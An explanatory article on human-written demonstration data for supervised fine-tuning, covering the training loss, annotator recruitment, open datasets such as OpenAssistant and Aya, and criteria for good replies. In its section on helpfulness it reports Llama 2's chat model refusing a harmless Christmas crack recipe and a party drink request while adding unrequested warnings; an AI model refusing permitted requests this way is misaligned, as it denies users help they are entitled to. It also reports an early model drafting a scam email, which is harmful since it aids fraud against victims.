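# Human-written demonstration data for instruction tuning: how it is collected and checked, and whether quality matters more than quantity

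## What is demonstration data, and how does a model learn from it?

Demonstration data are example conversations in which a person has written the reply that an AI assistant should give. Developers use them to turn a language model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt (everything the model receives before it replies) with a reply, and training adjusts the model until it assigns that reply a high probability. This training is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions. OpenAI used it as the first step in making InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and developers of chat assistants have generally kept it since.

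### What a base model does with a question

SFT starts from a base model, which has so far learned only to predict the next token of a text. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. For any text, the base model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process is the same whether the text is a question, a recipe or a football report.

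Predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user wants done, as Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). The standard illustration is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, then relativity, then the Big Bang, according to output The Decoder printed. This was a reasonable prediction, because on the web such a request may well appear in a list of exercises, followed by another exercise.

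A stronger base model may give the answer and then keep going. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling rules, and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

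What the base model lacks here is mostly not knowledge. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version through 18 standard language tests, and the averages were nearly identical, 49.3 and 49.2. On MT-Bench, where another model grades open-ended replies out of ten, the base model scored 1.16 and the chat version 6.63. (Meta had given the chat version further training after SFT, so SFT can't take credit for the whole gap.)

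Careful prompting closes part of the gap between a base model and one trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that human raters preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when the researchers put examples of instruction-following before GPT-3's prompt.

### One demonstration, and its format

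Here is an invented but typical demonstration, with the text the model trains on in bold. A system instruction, which the developer of an app would set, opens it: "You help people write short messages. Keep every message under thirty words." The user's first turn is "Tell my landlord the kitchen tap is leaking." The annotator, meaning the person who writes the example, replies: **"Hello, the kitchen tap has started leaking. Could you send someone to look at it this week? Thank you."** The user comes back with "Make it more urgent," and the annotator writes: **"Hello, the kitchen tap is leaking and needs repair at once. Could you send a plumber today? Thank you."**

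The second reply makes sense only in context, so its prompt consists of the system instruction, both user turns and the first reply.

Real demonstrations look much like this, though many have a single turn. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes two in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the reply. In one, the reply is a rhyming poem for remembering the first ten chemical elements. In the other, the user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the reply declines and suggests constructive feedback instead.

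The model receives the whole conversation as one string of tokens, so the string has to show who is speaking. Developers mark the speakers with a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that open each turn, name the speaker and close the turn. Templates differ between model families. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces several, including one for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with a system instruction that introduces the model by name, and one for Llama 3.1 with a knowledge cut-off date and a current date.

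The template also explains how a text predictor can behave as an assistant. After SFT, the model still only continues text. But when a user sends a message, the software wraps it in the template and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In every demonstration, a helpful reply followed that marker, so the most probable continuation is now an answer. Developers normally train on the closing marker as well, so the model learns to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) warns that using a template other than the model's own lowers the quality of the result.

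### The loss

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from reproducing the annotator's reply. For a prompt $x$ and a reply of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, that number is the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the annotator's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the annotator's earlier tokens. The earlier tokens are always the annotator's, even where the model would have written something else. Some papers use the sum instead of the mean.

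If a model gives the four tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is the mean of these, about 0.60. The loss would be zero only if every token had probability 1. Raising the second token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 would cut the loss by 0.17, while raising the last token's from 0.9 to 1 would cut it by only 0.03, so the loss can fall most where the annotator wrote tokens to which the model gave low probability. The loss does not measure whether a token is true or useful. Training therefore raises the probability of a wrong date just as it would a correct one, and the only way to prevent this is to check the reply before training.

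The sum includes only the reply tokens. The model still reads the prompt, but the prompt's tokens are masked, meaning they add nothing to the loss. An assistant never has to write the user's messages, so there is little point in training it to imitate them. When a conversation has several replies, developers differ over which ones to count. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil-first model, counts every assistant turn. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) counts only the last, so under that rule the first message to the landlord would not count and would lose its bold type.

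Masking the prompt is a convention, and it does not always give the best results. Shi and colleagues trained on prompt and reply together and found that this helped most when prompts were long and replies short, or when there were few examples. On one such set of 13,533 examples, it raised the win rate from 4.4% to 9.8% on AlpacaEval 1.0 (a model judge compares each reply with one from an older OpenAI model). On LIMA, a curated set of 1,030 examples, it made no real difference (33.1% with masking, 32.9% without). Their explanation is that the model overfits to very short replies because they give it so little to predict, and that training on the prompt tokens as well reduces this overfitting. Consistent with this, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that for data with short replies, giving each prompt token between 0.01 and 0.5 times the weight of a reply token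 improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests.

Developers must also choose how much weight to give long replies. They update the parameters once per batch of demonstrations, which requires combining the losses of many replies into one. If they average over all reply tokens in the batch, long replies weigh more. In a batch of one 20-token reply and one 380-token reply, the long one carries 95% of the weight. Similarly, a hundred factual answers of 20 tokens carry the same total weight as four essays of 500. If developers average within each conversation first, every conversation in the batch carries equal weight, regardless of length. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained the first way and then the second, with the switch meant to reduce the dominance of long outputs.

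Sometimes the weighting is accidental. Training software often splits a batch into parts to save memory. A common bug averages the loss within each part and then averages those averages, so a token's weight depends on which part it landed in. *Tulu 3* (2024) traces a performance problem to this family of bugs and switches to summing the loss. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two widely used training tools that still had the bug that spring, and measures a modest gain from fixing it. Two teams using the same demonstrations and nominally the same loss may therefore have weighted the data differently, which can distort comparisons of datasets across papers.

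### Epochs

An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Demonstration sets are small, so a single epoch changes the model very little. At 64 examples per update, 1,000 demonstrations give only 16 updates. Developers therefore train on the same examples several times. Touvron and colleagues trained for two epochs on the 27,540 annotations they had collected. Roitman's rule of thumb is two or three epochs for large sets and up to five for curated sets of under 10,000 examples, because with more epochs the model starts to memorise the format.

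Ouyang and colleagues trained for many more epochs, 16 in total, on about 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-back demonstrations rose after the first epoch, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but human ratings of the model's replies kept improving. This is probably because each held-back demonstration records only one of many good replies, so the model can get better at writing replies people like while giving less probability to that particular wording.

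Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested repetition by fixing the number of updates at 51,200 and varying the number of different examples. Olmo3-7B, an open base model, averaged 39% on hard maths and science questions after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, against 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Much of that gap arose because the single-epoch models finished only 24% of their answers before the length limit, compared with close to 89% for the 32-epoch models, and unfinished answers score nothing. The examples were also long chains of reasoning written by another model, which are very different from an annotator's three-sentence reply. Too much repetition can also hurt performance. With the same number of updates, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored highest, at 29%, when trained for 8 epochs, and only 12% when trained for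 128.

### Where SFT sits in training

Pretraining comes first and produces the base model, and it has traditionally taken nearly all the computing power. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's later training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggests that this training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a stronger version of this idea. Many developers now add a stage of training on selected maths, science and code text before SFT.

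Measurements inside the network partly support the view that SFT adjusts a model only lightly. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their SFT versions layer by layer. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, internal representations stayed almost the same through the first 56 layers, with a similarity above 0.98 (1 means identical structure). Similarity fell to about 0.94 in the last few layers. However, the layers that change most are apparently not the ones where training helps most. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on school maths problems after SFT on its middle layers only, compared with 28% after a standard method spread over all layers.

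After SFT, developers train the model on preferences. Annotators compare two or more replies to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons, called preference data, to train a reward model that scores replies. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

The other later stage uses checkable rewards, for tasks such as maths problems or coding tasks that come with tests. The model writes attempts, and a program checks them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely, without anyone having to write out a solution.

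According to Lambert, SFT trains the model token by token towards one given reply, whereas preference training uses judgements of whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid. Roitman goes further and lists things SFT cannot reliably teach, including when to refuse and when to admit ignorance. This is a generalisation from a textbook, and Touvron and colleagues did include refusals in their demonstrations. The later training stages still need a model that already answers questions, which SFT provides.

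Apple also uses SFT followed by reinforcement learning to train the models behind its Apple Intelligence features. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes collecting human-written dialogues for SFT. Apple lists four criteria for the dialogues (helpfulness, harmlessness, presentation and accuracy), aims for a diverse range of tasks, and checks that the data contain no personal information. It reports that quality mattered more than quantity in its experiments, but gives no figures to support this.

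## Who writes the demonstrations, and how?

OpenAI paid contractors to write InstructGPT's demonstrations, and it published enough detail for others to copy the process. Databricks, a data-processing company, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, both modelled their own collections on InstructGPT's. Other projects have relied on thousands of unpaid volunteers. Some annotators now correct a model's drafts instead of writing every reply themselves.

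### How OpenAI chose its annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. Some of the prompts would touch on controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who could recognise harmful text and respond to it with care. They gave candidates four tests:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, in a set of prompts and replies. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
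2. Candidates ranked several model replies to the same prompt, and the researchers measured how well these rankings agreed with theirs.
3. Candidates wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used the answers to build a team that covered many groups between them.

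The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 for the written replies. Self-assessment gave no score to compare, so the final choice relied on judgement.

Only one of these tests involved writing, and it covered only sensitive prompts. The screening didn't test whether candidates could explain photosynthesis or write a decent short story, which is closer to what most of the job required. The tests also favoured people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers.

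It isn't clear that the screening made much difference, at least for ranking. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them. Members of that group agreed with each other 77% of the time, against 73% for the screened group. The second group wrote no demonstrations, so we can't make the same comparison for writing.

New annotators went through onboarding and received detailed written instructions for each task. They could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers revised any instructions that turned out to be confusing or inconsistent. For each prompt, the annotator had to work out what its author wanted and write a reply, or skip the prompt if the task was very unclear.

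### Where InstructGPT's prompts came from

At first, OpenAI had too few prompts for its annotators to answer. GPT-3's users seldom typed instructions because the model was very bad at following them. OpenAI therefore asked the annotators to write prompts as well, and they wrote three kinds.

For plain prompts, annotators made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For user-based prompts, they based tasks on the uses people described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To protect the applicants' anonymity, a separate annotator first turned each description into a vague, general task.

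Few-shot prompts contained an instruction and several worked examples. Suppose an annotator writes "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and adds five tweets, each with the answer "Positive" or "Negative". OpenAI could turn this into five demonstrations, each of which shows the model four of the tweets with their answers and asks for the answer to the remaining one. In general, $K$ examples give $K$ demonstrations, each with $K-1$ examples in its prompt.

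OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers could now give the model instructions, and their prompts became a second source. OpenAI took prompts only from its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice warned users that their text might be used for training. It removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most about 200 from any one organisation.

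The final SFT set had 12,725 training prompts, of which annotators wrote 11,295 (89%) and customers wrote 1,430. Customers supplied more in the later training stages, with 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues describe their prompts as coming mainly from customers, which is true of these later stages but not of SFT.

The annotators also thought up fewer than 11,295 separate tasks, because OpenAI made several demonstrations from each few-shot instruction. Across the training and validation sets, the median reply to an annotator's prompt was only 18 tokens long, although the prompts averaged 437. This is probably because few-shot prompts contain many examples and often need only a one-word answer. The median reply to a customer's prompt was 39 tokens. Much of InstructGPT's demonstration data was therefore unlike the long,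 structured answers that people now associate with chatbots.

### Four open collections

OpenAI kept its demonstrations private. Over the next two years, other groups built datasets that anyone could download, and they found their writers in different ways.

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. More than 13,500 people contributed through a website (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). Aya, led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, recruited volunteers to write in languages that other datasets had neglected, and 2,997 people in 119 countries registered (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024, *Aya Dataset*).

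Databricks had its own employees write demonstrations because of a licensing problem. It had trained its first Dolly model on examples that a Stanford team generated with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbid using such output to build a competitor. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), customers asked most often whether they could use Dolly commercially, and they could not. Databricks therefore ran a contest among its 5,000 employees to write a dataset from scratch.

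Hugging Face took a route closer to OpenAI's. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* credits "skilled human annotators" with 10,000 examples.

| Dataset | Writers | Size | Languages | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Over 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages, 8,576 of them synthetic | 35 | A few people wrote a large share; mostly young men, according to a small survey |
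| Dolly (2023) | Thousands of Databricks employees | About 15,000 prompts with replies | English | Typos and factual errors; one company's interests |
| No Robots (2023) | "Skilled human annotators" | 10,000 examples | English | No account of who wrote it or how |
| Aya (2024) | 2,997 registered volunteers | 204,114 prompts with replies | 65 | Very few writers in some languages; some misread the format |

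The sizes are not directly comparable because OpenAssistant's figure includes user messages, and only 69,614 of its messages are assistant replies.

Databricks gave its employees short instructions. According to the copy of the dataset's card on DagsHub, employees wrote demonstrations in eight categories, most of which came from the InstructGPT paper. Databricks told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia. Partway through, they could also answer colleagues' questions as well as their own.

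The work took only two months, March and April 2023, and shows signs of haste. Microsoft Azure's catalogue page for the model trained on the data, *databricks dolly v2 12b*, includes a warning about typos and factual errors. The writers all worked for one company. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi acknowledged that the staff, though spread across 40 countries, did not fully represent the world's population, but argued that the data could still suit Databricks' intended business uses.

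No Robots closely follows InstructGPT, and its mix of tasks almost exactly matches that of OpenAI's customer prompts. It is also the hardest of the four to assess, because Hugging Face left blank the dataset card's fields for who the annotators were, how they worked and what limitations the data have. Skilled writers may well have produced better replies than volunteers or software engineers would, but readers can't check this from the card.

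### Getting usable work from volunteers

Volunteers tend to contribute only briefly. The average Aya contributor was active on five days of a year-long project, mostly soon after joining. If each volunteer has to write a whole conversation, many conversations will be left unfinished.

OpenAssistant dealt with this by asking volunteers for one message at a time. One volunteer writes an opening prompt, others each write a reply to it, and further volunteers write follow-ups to those replies. The messages form a conversation tree, in which any path from the opening prompt to a later message is a valid conversation. Someone who leaves after ten minutes has still added a usable message, and the website gives the next step to somebody else.

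Many more people wanted to write prompts than the project needed, so the website selected prompts at random to continue. In the released data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversation trees consist of a single prompt still waiting to be selected, and 10,968 are complete. Writing the assistant's replies was harder and often required research. The website gave more points for it, although many volunteers said they enjoyed it most.

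Both volunteer projects also needed contributors to check each other's work. OpenAssistant's volunteers labelled messages as spam or as breaking the guidelines, rated their quality and ranked competing replies. An author's points depended partly on these judgements, and a bad message could lose them points. A "Trollboard" of the users with the most complaints and down-votes helped the small team of moderators find the worst contributors among thousands.

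In Aya, one contributor wrote a prompt and reply, another edited them, and a third rated the edit. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced the Aya Score, an average of the ratings a contributor's work had received, and displayed it on a leaderboard.

Points and scores can lead contributors to depart from the written instructions. OpenAssistant's guidelines called for concise replies, but a progress bar under the text box encouraged contributors to write more. Aya's guidelines asked people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and replies became markedly longer once the score appeared. Editing made replies 25% longer on average. Singh and colleagues found that reviewers approved longer examples more often, but the correlation was only 0.27, so length was a poor predictor of approval.

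Peer review also needs enough contributors to check each other's work. In 12 of Aya's languages, five or fewer people wrote everything. In Zulu and Sindhi, one volunteer did all the writing and editing, so no second speaker corrected that person's mistakes or habits of phrasing. The number of examples was just as uneven, from 14,597 in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish. Writing was less concentrated in OpenAssistant, but a small group of very active users still wrote a significant share of the messages.

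A prolific contributor who misunderstands the task can do a lot of damage. One Aya volunteer submitted 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Arabic, each using the start of a passage as the prompt and the rest as the reply. Such examples teach a model to continue text, which is the base-model behaviour that SFT is supposed to replace. Singh and colleagues note that opening the prompt with an instruction to complete the extract would have made the format more suitable.

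Volunteers aren't a cross-section of the public either. In an OpenAssistant survey, 89% of respondents were male and the median age was 26. But only 270 people answered, and the project recruited them through Discord, a chat service, so the figures may not hold for all 13,500 volunteers. Aya has firmer numbers from its registration form. Among its users, 68% were men and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

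Even so, Aya collected material that a small team of contractors would have struggled to produce. Telugu speakers deliberately added Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry that chatbots handled badly. Some contributors wrote examples with their grandparents. Wolof was not on the organisers' original list of 101 languages, but it received enough contributions to be included in the dataset.

### Conversations with several turns

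A single prompt and reply is fairly easy to commission, but a longer conversation is harder because every user message after the first has to respond to the assistant's last reply.

The simplest method is to have one annotator write both sides of the conversation. This keeps it coherent, but the annotator already knows what the assistant will answer, so the invented user may never misunderstand, object or change the subject. The multi-turn example on the No Robots dataset card is a little neat in this way. A system instruction describes a timid chatbot that stutters, and the user then asks three unconnected factual questions and gets a hesitant answer to each.

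OpenAssistant avoids the problem by giving each turn to a different person, so nobody knows what the next person will write. Its guidelines encouraged sensible follow-up questions that built on the topic. But several people may have written the assistant's side, so its tone and knowledge can shift from turn to turn. The guidelines called for a consistent style, which strangers can maintain only roughly.

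In a third method, the annotator plays the user, a model drafts each reply, and the annotator corrects the draft before moving on. This saves a lot of typing, and the follow-up questions respond to what a model actually does. However, any wording the annotator doesn't change was written by the model.

In Aya, where each example was a single prompt and reply, a correction could be very small. The organisers loaded about a million machine-translated examples from existing datasets into the website for people to improve, partly to show newcomers what a prompt and reply should look like. An edited example qualified for the dataset if the changes to the prompt and reply added up to at least five characters, so fixing one word in a long translated paragraph could be enough. Only 7,757 edited translations reached the final dataset, less than 4% of the total. Two-thirds of all the edited examples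 were revisions of other volunteers' own writing.

### Apple's method for tool use

Correcting drafts is much more useful when the assistant has to use software tools, for example to search a calendar, send a message or change a database record. A single request may need several such steps, and writing them by hand would be slow because the annotator would have to compose each command in the right format and invent the software's responses.

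Apple's 2025 technical report, also titled *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a platform that connects a model to working tools. Some of the tools are stateful, meaning that using them makes changes that persist in later steps. People wrote realistic initial contents for the databases behind them.

The annotator types a request. The model calls one tool after another until it replies to the user. The platform then shows the annotator the whole trajectory, which includes every tool call, what each tool returned and the final reply.

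If something goes wrong, the annotator can go back to any turn in the conversation, correct the error and let the model continue from there. The platform resets the databases to their state at that turn. When the request is complete, the annotator can add follow-up requests until the task is done.

The reset keeps traces of the original mistake out of the corrected conversation. Suppose a user asks for a table for four on Friday, and the model books one for Saturday, then sends the guests the wrong date. The annotator goes back to the booking, changes the day and resumes. Without a reset, the Saturday booking would still be in the database, and the model might find it, try to cancel it or report a clash. Nothing in the corrected conversation would explain where that booking came from.

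Each correction leaves behind a failed attempt, so the finished data form a tree. The main stem holds one valid trajectory from the first request to the last reply, and the failed attempts branch off it. In an OpenAssistant tree, by contrast, every path is a conversation in its own right. Apple treats the main stem as the valid example for SFT. A failed branch and its correction could also serve as preference data, since they start from the same point and the correction is better, but Apple does not describe this use.

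Annotators focus their effort where the model fails, and they catch a bad step before later steps build on it. But the model writes most of the "human" demonstration, and an annotator who overlooks a clumsy but successful series of calls will pass it on as an example to imitate. Apple doesn't report how many trajectories it collected, how often annotators stepped in or how much the data improved its models, so the case for the method rests on its design.

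### Pay and working conditions

OpenAI surveyed InstructGPT's annotators anonymously, and 19 replied. 89% agreed that their pay was fair, and the rest were neutral. All were glad to have done the work, though about a third found it repetitive. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the survey was voluntary, OpenAI ran it itself, and people who had left unhappy were probably less likely to answer. Ouyang and colleagues also do not give an hourly rate, which makes "fair" hard to interpret. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the same wage goes much further in some of these countries than in others.

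OpenAssistant and Aya did not pay their contributors. Among the 270 people who answered OpenAssistant's survey, more than 95% were glad to have contributed, while 41% found the tasks repetitive. Aya's contributors mostly wanted their languages to have a place in new technology. The organisers thanked the most committed with gifts, but they could not ship anything to volunteers in Somalia or Yemen, and sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost 294 US dollars.

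Conditions in the volunteers' countries also affected the data. Power cuts and poor connections ended some online meetings early. Burmese had 35 keen volunteers at first, but they withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. The coordinator for Armenian left because of a conflict in Armenia. Nearly half of Aya's users worked in a phone browser, which is uncomfortable for writing long answers.

Paid annotation has since shifted towards specialists. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 generalist annotators and said it would greatly expand its team of specialists. Firms such as Mercor now recruit doctors, lawyers and bankers for AI developers. Besides writing example answers, these experts often write difficult problems and the criteria for marking them, because the later stages of training need tasks that a program or another model can grade.

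## What counts as a helpful, harmless, well-presented and accurate response?

Annotators who write or correct replies need a standard to work to. In the 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple names four criteria (helpfulness, harmlessness, presentation and accuracy) but does not define them. The closest it comes is in describing its preference data, where graders scored each reply on instruction following, safety, factuality and presentation. Apple later lists these scores as instruction following, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Since conciseness replaces presentation in the second list, Apple may have used "presentation" to mean mostly length, but this is a guess.

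Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published a page of instructions that explains "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples. The page comes from the instructions for grading OpenAI's finished models, so the people who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations may have read somewhat different wording. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues at Meta asked annotators for replies that were "informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless".

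### What each criterion means

A reply is helpful if it does what the user meant to ask for and helps with their task. For OpenAI, that included answering a badly worded question as the user intended it, not assuming that "football" means the American game, and asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing to follow. It also meant not inventing circumstances. In a polite reply to an email, for example, an annotator shouldn't write that the user is busy this time but free next weekend if the user never said so. Invention is acceptable in a letter to Socrates, because the user plainly expects it.

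If a user asks for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet usually made from crackers, toffee and chocolate, a good reply lists the ingredients and the steps. Llama 2's chat model treated Christmas crack as an illegal drug, which was inaccurate, and it refused the request and encouraged the user to seek help for addiction. Touvron and colleagues call this a false refusal, meaning a refusal of a harmless request. The model also refused a user who wanted a "bomb drink" for a party, and warned about serving alcohol to minors, whom the user hadn't mentioned.

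Annotators can judge helpfulness only from the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators could guess wrong about what a customer wanted.

A reply is accurate if its claims are true and it doesn't mislead. When the prompt supplies a text, as in a request to summarise an article, the reply must also add nothing that isn't in the text. A reviewer can check this by comparing the reply against the text. Of the InstructGPT training prompts that annotators labelled, they put about 27% in this category. For other prompts, a reviewer has to know the subject or look things up.

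OpenAI gives an example of a misleading reply to the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" An acceptable reply corrects the premise, because she has never served time in prison. A reply that it is "not totally clear" fails because it doesn't correct the user's mistake. Omissions can also mislead. Under Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample that the recruitment firm wrote for annotators who rank replies, a reply is accurate only if it includes all the relevant information.

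Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI adapted their criteria from an earlier framework of "helpful, honest, and harmless", but they measured truthfulness instead of honesty. Honesty means saying what one believes, and they had no way to find out what a model believes. Truthfulness is also the more useful standard for demonstrations, because an honest annotator can still get a date wrong.

A reply is harmless if neither reading it nor acting on it is likely to hurt anyone. OpenAI's definition covers physical, psychological and social harm to people, as well as damage to property, the environment and institutions that people depend on. Meta gave its annotators a shorter list of things replies must not promote or enable: crime, danger to the user or others, abusive behaviour, and sexually explicit content.

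An early version of Llama 2's chat model gave a harmful response when a user asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, writing a plausible plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery. A later version gave a harmless one by refusing, explaining that such emails are unethical and possibly illegal, and offering other help. A harmless reply doesn't have to be a refusal. Meta told annotators to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then give further information if possible.

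Harm is hard to judge because it depends on what people do with the text. An insult could upset a chatbot's user, but it could also help a developer train a filter that detects insults. OpenAI at first asked annotators whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation. It instead asked yes-or-no questions about features visible in the text, such as whether the reply denigrates a protected group, contains violent content, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These questions are easier to answer consistently, but they can miss harm that has no obvious sign, such as a wrong dose in a politely worded paragraph. A separate question about harmful advice covers that case, but answering it again requires some speculation.

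### Where presentation fits

A well-presented reply is clearly worded and easy to take in, with a length, layout and tone that suit the request. If a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, "It opened in 1889" passes. A reply fails if it repeats the question under a heading, lists the tower's height, weight and number of steps, and puts 1889 in the last bullet point. Even if every fact is true, the user has to search for the answer.

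InstructGPT's scheme has no separate category for presentation. OpenAI treated clear language as part of helpfulness, along with not rambling and not repeating the question. It put some aspects of tone, such as kindness and respect, under harmlessness. If a prompt set a limit, such as two paragraphs at most, OpenAI counted keeping to it as following instructions.

Such limits were common. Annotators found explicit constraints unrelated to safety in about 26% of the InstructGPT demonstration prompts they labelled, and sensitive content in only 0.9%. Some of the constraints will have concerned content rather than form. Even so, demonstration writers would have had to follow a user's constraint far more often than handle sensitive content.

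Meta explicitly asked for clear replies and tested candidates' writing before they could start. Candidates had 50 minutes for a test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and had to score 90% on the first part to continue. Meta's reviewers later required replies to be free of grammar and spelling mistakes, and could improve their structure and style themselves.

For a narrow task, developers can write presentation rules that a program can check. Apple's design teams wrote specifications for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes how the company then filtered model-written summaries with rules on length, format, point of view and voice. Apple used another model for harder checks, such as whether the original message supported the summary. No such specification could cover every request to a general assistant,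 because a good poem and a good tax answer are presented so differently, so general guidelines are looser. OpenAI's announcement of the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits".

### When the criteria conflict

Most requests can be answered in a way that meets all four criteria, but some can't. Touvron and colleagues observe that detailed instructions for making a bomb might be exactly what the user wants but are unsafe. Developers therefore need a rule for which criterion comes first, and they have chosen very different rules.

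| Developer or firm | What the annotators do | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training (Ouyang and colleagues) | Label InstructGPT's training data | Helpfulness |
| OpenAI, evaluation (Ouyang and colleagues) | Grade the finished models | Truthfulness and harmlessness, with an exception outside high-stakes subjects |
| Meta (Touvron and colleagues) | Write Llama 2's demonstrations | Harmlessness, if the prompt could lead to a problematic reply |
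| Mercor | Rank model replies | Helpfulness, then accuracy, then harmlessness |

OpenAI put helpfulness first when training its models, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading them. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting these first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They thought developers would probably want to decide for themselves what the model refuses, since different applications carry different risks. They were also concerned that the model might learn to refuse innocent requests. They left the problem for later work. The choice probably affected only a small part of the SFT data, because so few of the demonstration prompts were sensitive.

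As an exception to OpenAI's evaluation rule, graders could prefer a reply that was much more helpful but only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was about a high-stakes subject such as loans, therapy, medicine or law. If two replies were about equally helpful but had different faults, graders preferred the one less likely to harm the end user. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant.

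Meta also put safety first in its preference data. It left out every comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because it assumed that people would also find the safer reply better.

In a 2022 project, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant as they compared model replies. It hoped that the variety of their judgments would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts. People may well have a sound intuition for what is helpful, but they have to check facts to judge accuracy. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although a dead link is about the easiest false claim to catch.

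### OpenAI's current specification

The Model Spec is the most detailed current scheme that OpenAI has published. OpenAI (2024) intended the first draft partly as guidelines for annotators who create data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company had not yet used the draft that way, though it had based parts of it on its earlier instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company now trains its models towards the specification and evaluates them against it. The article also states that the specification isn't a training recipe, and it doesn't mention demonstrations. The specification probably influences any demonstrations OpenAI still collects, but there is no public evidence that annotators write to it directly.

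The specification does not put the four criteria in a single order. It sorts rules by who can override them:

- Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, most of which forbid serious harm.
- Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that give way only to an explicit instruction.
- Tone and style are looser defaults, which the model can adapt to hints in the conversation.

The model can answer casually when a user writes in slang, without being told to. But it should correct a false rumour even if the user seems to hope the rumour is true, and it should make a one-sided case for the rumour only if the user asks for one.

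The Llama 2 demonstration that declines to write a brutal roast follows Meta's guidelines. Under the Model Spec, however, a model should generally write the roast, because the user's request outranks the default against abuse. A developer who reuses another company's demonstrations therefore also adopts its judgements about cases like this.

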